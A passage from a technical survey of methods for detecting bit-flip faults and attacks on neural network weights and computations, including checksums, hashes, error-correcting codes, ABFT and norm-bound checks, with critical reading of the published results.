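| Keyed cryptographic code | Misses about 2^(−b) of random changes | An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid code for changed weights, so the codes can be kept in ordinary memory |

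Designers can strengthen the weaker types of signature by keeping some detail secret, such as the order in which the checker reads the weights. This makes it harder for an attacker to deliberately produce a collision, meaning two sets of weights with the same signature. It does not give the guarantee of a keyed cryptographic code, but it may be enough against Rowhammer, where the attacker can flip only certain bits and each flip takes effort.

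### RADAR, a two-bit checksum

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) presents a very short checksum designed around the progressive bit-flip attack, in which a program picks the most damaging bits to flip, one after another. The researchers ran this attack 100 times, with 10 flips each time, on each of two image classifiers with 8-bit weights. In the small ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight, and in the larger ResNet-18, 913 did. The flips were also scattered, so few groups of weights contained more than one.

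RADAR computes a signature for each group of G weights as follows:

1. It builds the group from weights that are far apart in the layer, which is called interleaving. In a layer of 128 weights with a spacing of 8, the first group consists of weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.
2. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights the checker adds and which it subtracts.
3. The result is a sum M, of which the checker keeps two bits:

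S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. One flipped top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flipped top bits in the same group either change M by 256, which changes S_A, or cancel out and leave M unchanged.

If the key makes the checker subtract the second weight in the example, the clean sum is 50 + 20 + 80 = 150 and the two bits are 0 and 1. The double flip that the plain checksum missed changes the sum to −78 − 108 + 80 = −106 and the bits to 1 and 1, so RADAR detects the fault.

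The key stops an attacker from knowing which pairs of bit flips cancel, but it does not reduce the number of pairs that do. If the checker adds one weight and subtracts the other, two flips in the same direction cancel instead of two in opposite directions. The key may even make detection slightly worse against the unmodified attack, because 897 of the 913 top-bit flips in ResNet-18 changed a 1 to a 0, and two flips in the same direction never cancel without the key.

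With interleaving, RADAR detected about 95% of flips in ResNet-18, even with large groups. In ResNet-20 without interleaving, it detected nearly all flips with very small groups but only about 70% with groups of 64. These rates count individual flips, and detecting one is enough to raise the alarm. In a simulated layer of 512 weights with 10 random top-bit flips, RADAR missed all 10 about once in 100,000 trials with groups of 32, and once in a million with groups of 16.

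The missed flips matter more for the repair. When a signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero and keeps running. Most weights are already close to zero, so zeroing a small group changes little. The table shows the accuracy after 10 flips and this repair, with interleaving. Without the repair, the attack reduced accuracy from 90.2% to 18.0% for ResNet-20 and from 69.8% to 0.2% for ResNet-18.

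| Network | Group size | Accuracy after repair | Signature storage | Inference overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 81.1% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 78.0% | about 4 KB | not reported |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 61.3% | about 2 KB | not reported |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 66.3% | about 22 KB | not reported |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 65.0% | about 11 KB | not reported |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 60.7% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |

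The storage figures marked "about" are calculated from two bits per group. The paper's abstract is more favourable than its results. Its overhead of below 1% excludes interleaving, and its repaired accuracy for ResNet-18 is above 69%, compared with 61–66% in the table. Zeroing is best used as an emergency measure until the system can reload the weights, since ResNet-20 with groups of 32 is still 29 percentage points below its clean accuracy after zeroing.

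Li and colleagues also compared RADAR with a CRC that detects any one or two flipped bits in a group. In their simulation of a small eight-core processor, the CRC added 27% to the inference time of ResNet-20 and took up 28.7 KB. For ResNet-18, it added 9.7% and took up 36.4 KB. The CRC is a stronger check than RADAR because it covers every bit of every weight.

### What two bits miss

RADAR detects flips in lower bits much less reliably. If a flip changes M by δ, where δ is smaller than 128, the signature changes only if M crosses a multiple of 128. For a random sum, the chance of this is δ/128, so RADAR detects 50% of flips in the second-highest bit, 25% in the next and less than 1% in the lowest. Averaged over all eight bits, it detects about 25% of random single flips. Most of the flips it misses do little damage, but those in the second-highest bit can still be harmful.

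An attacker who avoids the top bits needs more flips. On ResNet-20, Li and colleagues needed about 30 flips in second-highest bits to do as much damage as 10 in top bits. If each of the 30 has a 50% chance of escaping and all are in different groups, RADAR would almost certainly detect the attack, since the chance of missing every flip is about one in a billion, but it would zero only about half of the corrupted groups. Adding a third bit to the signature, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, catches these flips but increases signature storage by 50%.

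Stealthier attacks can succeed with fewer bit flips. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) planted a hidden behaviour in ResNet-20 with only 10 flips and hardly changed its normal accuracy. They point out that such an attack could evade RADAR by not flipping the top bits. They estimate that protecting all the bits of ResNet-20 would raise RADAR's overhead to 40%, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of bits protected.

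That estimate is probably too high, because the sum M already depends on every bit. Storing nine bits of M instead of two would detect any single bit flip without requiring more additions. The signatures would grow to about 37 KB for ResNet-20, which is more than the CRC needs, and 25 KB for ResNet-18, which is less.

### HASHTAG, a hash of the most sensitive layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash that depends on all the bits of a weight, but they apply it only to the layers that an attacker is most likely to choose. To find these layers, they estimate how much the network's error L would change if a weight p changed its sign. Going from p to −p is a step of 2p, so the error changes by roughly 2p × ∂L/∂p, where ∂L/∂p is the rate at which the error responds to the weight. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives the weight's sensitivity:

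S(p) = (p × ∂L/∂p)²

A layer's score is the average over its five most sensitive weights. The score uses five because the progressive bit-flip attack, on average, hit the same layer no more than about five times.

Each selected layer gets an 8-bit Pearson hash. The method uses a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from zero, the checker combines the running hash h with the next weight x and looks up the result:

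new h = T[h ⊕ x]

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. In a smaller example with 2-bit weights, T maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 0, 3 and 1, respectively.

| Weights | Hash after each weight | Final hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 3 | 3 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 |

In the second row, only the first weight has changed. T always maps different inputs to different outputs, so the final hash also differs. HASHTAG therefore detects every fault that changes exactly one weight in a hashed layer, whichever bits flip.

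In the third row, the last weight has also changed, and its new value happens to restore the original hash. Only one of the four possible values does this. With 8-bit weights, only one value in 256 does, so a change to several weights in a layer goes undetected with a probability of about 1/256, or 0.4%. In an experiment with streams of 1,000 values, the measured collision rate approached 0.4% whether 2 or 16 values changed.

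If an attack changes several weights in each of l hashed layers, it has to escape in all of them:

P(miss) = (1/256)^l

The detection rate is then 99.6% for one layer and 99.998% for two. For l layers, (1/256)^l is the probability of a miss, although the paper gives it as a lower bound on detection. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot deliberately cause a hash collision. HASHTAG hashes the weights in a secret order to ensure this.

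### How far the perfect score goes

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive bit-flip attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers with 8-bit weights, until accuracy fell below that of random guessing. This took an average of 3 flips for MobileNetV2 and 90 for VGG11. Their method, HASHTAG, detected every attack by hashing one layer in VGG11 and AlexNet, two in ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, three in ResNet-34 and five in MobileNetV2. It raised no false alarms, as expected from an exact comparison.

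Each hashed layer needs a 256-byte table and a one-byte hash, so five layers take up just under 1.3 KB. Hashing took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the inference time on a small embedded GPU.

These results provide little evidence about other faults. The number of layers was chosen as the smallest that gave 100% detection, apparently on the same attacks used to calculate the score. Fifty attacks without a miss are also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

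A bigger problem is that the paper assumes the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but the attack program it tested was not written to avoid them. The recommended setup leaves 19 of ResNet-18's 21 layers without a hash, and an attacker could confine the bit flips to those. HASHTAG would also miss every random hardware fault outside the hashed layers.

An earlier method, *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020), also covers only the sensitive weights. It encodes them in a form meant to distinguish an attack, whose flips tend to cluster, from harmless random flips. Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared HASHTAG with the published results for weight encoding and RADAR:

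| Network | Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Storage | Overhead on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weight encoding | 96% | 12% | 47 KB | not reported |
| ResNet-20 | RADAR | 97.5% | 0% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | 100% | 0% | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 8 layers | 100% | 0% | 2.1 KB | 0.03% |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR | 96.2% | 0% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
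| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG, 7 layers | 100% | 0% | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet-34 | Weight encoding | 100% | 4% | 302 KB | not reported |
| ResNet-34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | 100% | 0% | 0.8 KB | under 0.01% |
| MobileNet | Weight encoding | 100% | 6% | 26 KB | not reported |
| MobileNet | HASHTAG, 5 layers | 100% | 0% | 1.3 KB | under 0.01% |

This comparison overstates HASHTAG's advantage over RADAR. RADAR's rates count individual bit flips, while HASHTAG only reports whether a layer has changed. If both rates counted detected attacks, RADAR's would probably be close to 100% as well.

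The paper also says that HASHTAG runs 175–183 times faster than RADAR, but this ratio compares overheads as fractions of very different inference times. One ResNet-18 inference took 20.9 seconds on the processor used for HASHTAG and 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation. HASHTAG added about 2 milliseconds and RADAR about 60, a factor of roughly 30. HASHTAG also checked only a third of the layers, whereas RADAR checked all of them.

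### Covering the whole network

Leaving layers out of HASHTAG saves little storage. If all 21 layers of ResNet-18 shared one table, their hashes would need 277 bytes in total. The main overhead is the time it takes to read and hash every weight, which the section on inference time covers.

Weight encoding is much harder to extend to every layer. Tol and colleagues estimate that covering all of ResNet-34 would take 834 seconds and 375 MB, several times the size of the model. They consider full coverage necessary because their attack spreads its bit flips over all the layers.

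The storage needed for checksums of small groups grows in proportion to the size of the model. With RADAR's two bits per group of 512 weights, a language model with 7 billion weights needs 3.4 MB of protected memory, and with groups of 8 it needs 219 MB. Larger groups save memory but make the repair coarser. One 32-byte SHA-256 hash could cover the entire model, but a mismatch would not show where the fault is, so the operator would have to reload everything. A Merkle tree, introduced earlier for checking single neurons, is a compromise that stores the hashes of the groups in ordinary memory and only the top hash in protected memory.

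### Weights that carry their own check

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) stores every weight as a codeword, a longer string of bits from a fixed list. Its shortest code for 4-bit weights uses 7-bit codewords. Only 16 of the 128 possible strings are valid, and any two valid strings differ in at least three places. Flipping one or two bits of a codeword therefore never produces a valid string, so a detector can recognize the fault without a stored reference value.

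They assigned the codewords so that the changes attackers favour require the most bit flips. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping one bit turns one into the other. In the code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, so all seven bits must flip.

For three published attacks on image classifiers, they calculated that the code with the best results requires on average up to 7.6 times as many bit flips for 4-bit weights and 12.4 times as many for 8-bit weights. They took the weight changes from attacks on unprotected networks and counted how many flips the same changes would need if the weights were stored in the code. An attacker who knew the code could look for different changes that need fewer flips, so the only firm guarantee is that changing a weight takes at least three or four flips, depending on the code.

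The codes increase memory use by 75–125% for 4-bit weights and 50–75% for 8-bit weights, far more than any of the signatures above. Decoding the weights before every inference increased ResNet-20's running time by about 37% on a desktop processor.

Velčický and colleagues recommend decoding only once in about 1,000 inferences, because Rowhammer flips bits slowly. They say that one attack on the encoded ResNet-20 would take at least 11 seconds. At the rate they cite, 0.31 flips per second, the average attack of 36 flips would take almost two minutes, so the safety margin is wider than they state. They suggest using regular decoding as a detector and expect it to catch every attack attempt, but they did not test this.

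### Cryptographic checks on the chip

Special circuits can make strong checks practical even on small devices. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip built for smart cards that identify users by thumbprint. The weights are stored in external memory, so they are exposed to electromagnetic pulses on their way to the chip.

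A separate 64-bit cryptographic code for every 64 weights of 8 bits would take up 12.5% more memory. The chip avoids this by combining two weaker ideas:

1. Before deployment, engineers replace the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, chosen so that the weight has an even number of 1s. This costs a little precision but no memory.
2. They arrange each block of 64 weights in rows, with all the top bits in one row, all the second-highest bits in the next and so on. Then they encrypt the block.
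3. The chip decrypts each block as it arrives and accepts it only if all 64 weights have even parity.

Parity alone would miss any two flips in the same weight. Encryption fixes this because changing even one encrypted bit scrambles a whole row and so affects a random selection of the 64 weights. Each weight then has even parity with probability 1/2, and the block passes with probability (1/2)⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. An attacker without the key cannot improve these odds by choosing which bits to flip.

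The same encryption circuit runs alongside the network and also detects faults in the computation. Encryption hardware is very sensitive to disturbances, so a pulse strong enough to disrupt the network's arithmetic will probably disrupt the cipher too. The cipher's own parity check then raises an alarm.

Maji and colleagues made 100,000 attempts to inject errors into each of three targets, the model, its inputs and its computations, and the chip detected all of them. The protection enlarged the circuit by 5.9% and raised the energy for each multiplication and addition by 37%. A journal version, *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* (2024), extends the work to clock glitches. The sensor is less suited to detecting a permanent defect in a single multiplier, because such a defect would not disturb the cipher.

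### Flipped bits in the program

A signature of the weights does not cover the network's program code. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped every bit of the code, one at a time, in 13 networks compiled into standalone programs. On average, 2.9% of these flips reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. In one example, a flip turns one instruction into two others that end the current function early, so the rest of the calculation never runs.

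A bit flip in the comparison code can also disable the check. Adding a second checksum to protect that code doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker could disable that one too.

BitShield links two checks through a checksum of the program code. Before every layer, it compares this checksum with a stored value and stops the program if they differ. After the last layer, a second check measures how the network's output would have to change to become a random guess, and raises an alarm if the result is outside the range observed on training data. This check can also detect corrupted weights. BitShield stores the numbers used by the second check in scrambled form, and the program needs the code's current checksum to unscramble them. If someone has changed the code, the checksum is wrong, so the numbers are unscrambled incorrectly and the second check very likely raises an alarm.

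BitShield stopped 97.5% of simulated attacks by opponents who knew the defence. This figure is the average for three kinds of attack: one on the weights, of which it stopped 92.5%, and two on the code, of which it stopped all. BitShield increased inference time by an average of 2.5%.

Nearly half of the 5,000 attacks on the code failed because the attacker found no usable bit to flip, and the two checks caught about another half. The checks caught 89% of attacks on weights. When the attacker avoided up to 90% of the bits that most affect the second check, the success rate of attacks on weights rose to 15%. An exact signature of the weights would be harder to evade, so it would complement these checks.

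### Cached attention values

A weight signature does not cover a language model's keys and values. These are intermediate results that the model stores for every token it has read, to avoid reprocessing earlier text for each new token. The serving program vLLM shares them between requests that begin with the same text, such as an operator's standard instructions, so one copy in GPU memory serves many users.

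Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in these blocks in 2,400 trials with the language model Qwen3-8B. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a bfloat16 number, the model almost never produced gibberish, but it usually wrote fluent answers that differed from the correct ones for at least some requests. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of names for an atom. Flips in the top exponent bit made the output collapse in 127 of 150 trials.

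The damage lasted as long as the corrupted values stayed in the cache. The share of altered answers did not decline over 100 further requests. Requests that began with different text were unaffected, so an operator who monitors average quality might not notice the problem.

They protect the cache with a signature. When vLLM has filled a block of 16 tokens, the software computes the block's SHA-256 hash, then recomputes it each time a new request uses the block. If the hashes differ, the software discards the block and calculates the values again. In a test, this caught all 120 bit flips, with no false alarms in 3,000 requests. The check cannot detect values that were already wrong when the software computed the first hash, for example because of a corrupted weight.

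The measured overhead was too small to distinguish from noise, but the test machine handled one request at a time, and its processor and GPU share the same memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MB per block from the GPU to the processor. If a bit flips after a block is checked but before the GPU uses it, the error goes undetected until the next check. Yamamoto and Matsuura offered a patch in April 2026 to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they considered such an attack implausible in current deployments.

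### Errors in the arithmetic

A signature normally still matches when a defective chip computes wrong results from intact weights. The defective circuit might corrupt the recomputed signature, but only if the check uses that circuit. This is unlikely on many accelerators, because hashing relies on simple integer operations and table lookups, while specialized matrix units perform most of the network's computation. Catching errors in those units requires checking the results of the matrix multiplication itself.

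## Checksums of the layer computation

A checker can predict the sum of a matrix multiplication's outputs from its inputs. Comparing this prediction with the actual sum takes far less work than repeating the layer, and it covers every neuron on every inference. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), in 1984. It can catch arithmetic errors. It can also catch corrupted weights, but only if the prediction is computed from clean weights, which several recent implementations don't do.

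### One equation for a whole layer

Take a layer y = Wx and any list of numbers r with one entry per neuron. Multiply each output by its entry in r and add up the products. This total is written rᵀy. Because y = Wx, the checker can also get it by combining r with the weights first:

rᵀy = rᵀ(Wx) = (rᵀW)x

The list rᵀW has one number per input. If every entry of r is 1, rᵀy is the sum of the outputs and rᵀW contains the column sums of W.

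Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first with weights 2 and 1 and the second with weights 3 and 5. For the inputs 4 and 2, the outputs are

y₁ = 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 and y₂ = 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22

and their sum is 32. The column sums are 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6, which predict 5 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 32. If a glitch turns the first output into 14, the outputs add up to 36 and the checker raises an alarm.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs 16.8 million multiplications. With stored column sums, the check needs only 4,096 more, plus additions.

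A second total can locate the error if only one output is wrong. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that uses a sum with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on alongside the plain sum. In the example, the plain totals differ by 4. The weighted totals are 14 + 2 × 22 = 58 and 10 + 2 × 22 = 54, so they also differ by 4. The ratio of the weighted difference to the plain difference is 1, so the error is in the first output, and the checker can subtract 4 from it and continue. An error of 4 in the second output would have given a ratio of 2.

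### Clean and recomputed checksums

Now suppose that a bit flip changes the first weight from 2 to 6. The first output becomes 26, and the outputs add up to 48. Whether the checker notices depends on where it gets the column sums:

| Source of the column sums | Column sums | Predicted total | Actual total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from the clean weights | 5 and 6 | 32 | 48 | Yes |
| Recomputed from the corrupted weights | 9 and 6 | 48 | 48 | No |

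If the weights in memory are W + E instead of W, the layer computes (W + E)x. With the stored rᵀW, the expected and actual totals differ by rᵀEx. If the sums are recomputed from the corrupted weights, both totals equal rᵀ(W + E)x, so the difference is zero for any E. The reference value must therefore come from clean weights and stay in protected memory, like a signature.

Storing rᵀW also saves time when the layer processes a single input. *Maverick* (2026) points out that computing rᵀW afresh takes as much work as the multiplication it is meant to check. When a layer processes many tokens together, one rᵀW serves them all, so recomputing it adds relatively little work. That may be why designers who worry only about arithmetic errors often recompute it.

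With many tokens, the checker can also avoid weight sums. It adds up the inputs of all the tokens, multiplies this sum by W, and compares the result with the sum of the tokens' outputs. Both sides of the comparison use the W in memory, so this version cannot detect a corrupted weight either.

### Plain sums and secret random sums

Plain sums miss errors that cancel. If the outputs in the example become 14 and 18 instead of 10 and 22, they still add up to 32. Like a sum checksum, stored column sums miss weight changes that cancel within a column, whatever the input.

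Freivalds' check replaces the 1s with secret random numbers. With r = (3, 7), the correct total is 3 × 10 + 7 × 22 = 184, while the incorrect outputs 14 and 18 give 168.

To find the probability of a miss, let dᵢ be the error in output i. The check misses the fault only if

r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₘdₘ = 0

At least one error is nonzero, say d₁. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of r₁ makes the sum zero. If r₁ is equally likely to take any of q values, then

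P(miss) ≤ 1/q

and k independent random lists reduce this to at most (1/q)ᵏ. Entries that are only 0 or 1 miss up to half of all errors, so 20 lists are needed to get down to about one in a million. A single list with about two billion possible values per entry misses at most one error in two billion. The formula assumes exact arithmetic, for example with whole numbers modulo a prime.

The proof in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) requires the result to be final before anyone draws r, since someone who knew r could choose errors that cancel. It also requires the checker to tie the inputs and weights to trusted records. Otherwise the system could verify one multiplication and then use the result of another.

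Using a new r for every inference would require calculating rᵀW from clean weights each time. *Slalom* (2018), a method for checking neural network layers computed by an untrusted machine, avoids this by calculating the product once and keeping r secret. Reusing r for n checks makes the bound on the miss probability at most n times larger. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) also calculates the products in advance. For a network with L layers and k random lists per layer, it gives a bound of L/qᵏ on the probability of missing an error in any layer.

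With a fixed r, as with a fixed hash, a change to the weights can go undetected on every input, and repeating the check then doesn't help. But changing a single weight by Δ shifts the total by rᵢ·Δ·xⱼ, which is zero only if rᵢ or the input xⱼ is zero. In exact arithmetic, plain sums, where every rᵢ is 1, catch any single corrupted weight as soon as its input is nonzero, and they are good enough for most random faults. Secret random numbers are worth using against an attacker who can arrange for errors to cancel.

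### Why rounding needs a threshold

As with rechecked neurons, the two totals must match exactly in integer networks but can differ slightly in floating-point networks, because they are rounded at different steps. The largest difference the checker allows is called the threshold.

The classical threshold is proportional to K·u, where K is the number of products in each output and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. Its derivation requires K·u to be at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, calculated it for K = 4,096:

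| Format | K·u | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| float16 | 4 | No |
| bfloat16 | 32 | No |

When they tried the check in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

Gao and colleagues estimate the rounding difference from the data instead. They need to know how widely the values in each row of a matrix spread, and they use the rule that the variance is at most

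(largest − mean) × (mean − smallest)

so one pass over the row is enough. In bfloat16, their thresholds were 48–158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300–4,233 times for an older method. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting.

Another test flipped single exponent bits in bfloat16 numbers. The check caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits and nearly all in the fifth, but at most 20% in the lowest. The check was less sensitive for larger matrices because they accumulate more rounding error.

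Accelerators typically multiply 16-bit numbers, add up the products in 32 bits, and round only the final result to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check after it can. The earlier check requires changes to the multiplication program. On Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, the protected multiplication took 12% longer on average.

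### A threshold measured on clean runs

Another approach, used by Khosla (2026) in *Calibrating the Checksum*, is to measure how large the differences get without faults. The test used bfloat16 on one NVIDIA T4 graphics card. It multiplied random tables of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers and compared the two totals for each row of the result. In a language model, a row could be one token's outputs. The test divided each difference by the total that the row would have if all its products were positive, so that rows with larger numbers didn't appear to have larger errors.

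Khosla wanted at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Since each multiplication has 4,096 rows, a row may exceed the threshold only about once in four billion times, which is too rare to measure directly. Khosla therefore collected almost 80 million fault-free differences, fitted a curve to the largest 1% and extended it to get a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but a second fit to the largest 0.1% gave a threshold only 6% higher.

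The next test flipped bits in the finished results. The table shows the share of 200 trials in which the check raised an alarm, counting all faults, harmful or not.

| Flipped bits | One flip | Four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Four highest exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Four lowest exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| Four highest fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Three lowest fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

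The check caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. It caught no faults in 600 trials with flips in the lowest fraction bits, including trials with two or four flips. Longer sums did not hide faults better, because the rounding noise shrank in step with the fault's relative size. Khosla had expected that they would.

The first version of the checksum added all the rows into a single number before comparing, and it missed every sign flip. The early analysis also did not count infinities and "not a number" results as alarms, so it understated detection of flips in the highest exponent bits by up to 14 percentage points.

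All these faults were in outputs, not weights. Khosla's check also recomputes its prediction from the tables in memory, so a weight corrupted before the multiplication would affect the prediction and the actual result equally. The 76% figure therefore doesn't show how well the method detects corrupted weights.

Even with stored clean sums, a check with this threshold could catch only flips in the top exponent bit of a weight. All the numbers in the test lay between −1 and 1, and the divisor was about 4.2 million per row, so the threshold corresponds to an error of about 13 in a row's total. A flip in any other bit leaves the weight between −2 and 2 and changes an output by at most 2. A threshold 1,000 times lower, which might be possible if the check ran before the last rounding, would correspond to an error of about 0.013 and catch many more flips.

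A similar calculation applies to defective chips, which often produce zeros. The outputs in this test had a standard deviation of about 21, so wrongly setting one to zero would shift the total by more than 13 only about half the time.

### A trial on defective machines

Ma and colleagues tested ABFT on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they computed wrong results. They trained language models on these machines and ran the same training on a healthy one, so that any difference showed an error. In one such experiment in bfloat16, 12 of the 15 machines produced wrong values. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

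They then added ABFT to every linear layer, using float32 so that the classical threshold was valid. The check raised frequent alarms on only one machine and few or none on the other 14. They suggest three reasons:

- **The errors were too small or too rare.** On one machine, about 0.5% of the attention outputs were wrong. Ma and colleagues estimate that even if all of these fell in a single row, the row's total would probably stay below the threshold.
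- **The check reduced the errors.** Defective chips tend to fail more under heavy load, and the extra steps left the multiplication units less busy. The machine that later triggered the alarms had shown errors at every training step under light monitoring, but only rarely under closer monitoring.
- **The errors happened elsewhere.** ABFT covers only matrix multiplications, not the steps between them.

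Khosla describes this as a failure on 14 of 15 machines, but that figure doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody counted how many multiplications went wrong during the ABFT run and the earlier error counts came from a different number format. Still, these were real defects rather than simulated bit flips, so the result is a good reason not to rely on ABFT alone.

### Limits on the size of the outputs

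A simpler check asks whether an output is larger than it could possibly be. The norm of a list of numbers, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a neuron with weights w and inputs x can never produce a sum larger in size than

‖w‖ × ‖x‖

The neuron used in earlier sections has weights 0.25, −0.10 and 0.40 and inputs 2, 1 and 0.5. Their norms are 0.48 and 2.29, so its sum must lie between −1.10 and 1.10. The correct sum is 0.60. Checking this range detects an error that changes the sum to 10³⁸ but misses one that changes it to −0.68.

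In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared this check with ABFT, using Gao and colleagues' thresholds. To save memory, they used one limit per layer, based on the largest norms. They tested four ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion weights and the router of Mixtral-8x7B, the small layer that chooses which experts process each token. In each run, they picked a small block of one layer's outputs and flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 of those outputs. They did 8,000 runs for each combination of model, question set and method.

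In the ordinary models, the norm limits' detection rate averaged 99% of ABFT's, but in the router it was only 55% of ABFT's. Neither method raised a false alarm. Both missed some faults that changed the model's answer, including flips in low fraction bits.

The near tie suggests that ABFT's thresholds in bfloat16 are so loose that it, too, catches mostly huge errors. Altenbernd and colleagues think ABFT has a tighter threshold in the router because the router has only eight outputs. Smaller errors also matter more there, because they can send a token to the wrong expert.

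ABFT added about 6–13% to the inference time. The norm limits added less than 5%, and almost nothing for the two larger of the three models timed. When the models processed 64 requests at once, ABFT's overhead fell close to that of the norm limits. These figures exclude the time to calculate the thresholds, which Altenbernd and colleagues measured separately.

They did not test corrupted weights, but their formulas show that their ABFT would generally miss them. It adds up the inputs over the tokens and multiplies the sum by the weights in memory, so a corrupted weight affects both sides of the comparison. One variant calculates some quantities in advance from clean weights, but ABFT uses these only to set the threshold. A very large corrupted weight could still trigger an alarm, because the rounding error would grow while the threshold stayed the same.

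The norm limits also miss a corrupted weight if the software calculates the norms from the weights in memory, because the limit then rises with the output. If the norms were calculated from clean weights and stored, the check could catch a weight that has become enormous, but it would still miss most moderate changes.

### Protecting only some layers

Huang and colleagues reduce the overhead of ABFT by applying it only to layers with no more outputs than inputs, such as the last layer of each attention block. They chose these layers because, in their fault injection tests, layers with fewer outputs than inputs amplified errors, while layers with more outputs than inputs tended to dampen them.

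Across three language models and four tasks, protecting only some of the layers prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from computation faults. The protected layers account for about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. The saving in time could be smaller than the saving in operations, as the section on inference time explains. Engineers also have to modify fewer GPU programs.

The 80–90% figure measures recovered accuracy, not detected faults. This version of ABFT also misses corrupted weights, because its formula multiplies the summed inputs by the weights in memory. The choice of layers would need to be tested separately for faults in stored weights.

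### One check across attention

Ordinary ABFT cannot carry a checksum through a language model's whole attention step, because a nonlinear operation called softmax sits between the matrix multiplications. For each token, the model scores how relevant every other token is, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The model then averages the tokens' value vectors, using the shares as weights.

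In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) attach to each value list the sum of its entries. The hardware averages these sums along with the entries, and the result must equal the sum of the output's entries.

For example, if two tokens have the value lists (2, 4) and (6, −2) and shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the output is (5, −0.5), which adds up to 4.5. The value lists add up to 6 and 4, so the extra number is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4, which is also 4.5.

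The method, called Flash-ABFT, needs one comparison, whereas ordinary ABFT checks each multiplication separately. In a simulated accelerator design, the added circuits increased area by at most 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%. Titopoulos and colleagues flipped random bits in the accelerator's registers while it ran the first attention layer of four language models. They report that the check detected 96.9–98.9% of all faults. In another 0.6–2.7% of trials, the flip hit the checking circuit and caused a false alarm.

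The high detection rate is hard to reconcile with the formula. The extra number and the output use the same shares, so an error in the shares should affect both equally. If a fault changes the shares in the example to 0.5 and 0.5, the output becomes (4, 1), which adds up to 5, and the extra number is also 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. The check should therefore miss errors in the scores and the softmax, yet the tests included flips in the registers that feed the scores. It is safer to treat Flash-ABFT as a check on the final averaging.

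Titopoulos and colleagues also assume that the data entering the attention step are correct, so the check will not flag wrong values produced by a corrupted weight in an earlier layer.

### Identities for activation functions

The nonlinear functions that turn weighted sums into activations need their own checks. In *MAED*, Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026) use mathematical identities for this. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, is

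y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and rearranging it gives

y / (1 − y) = eˣ

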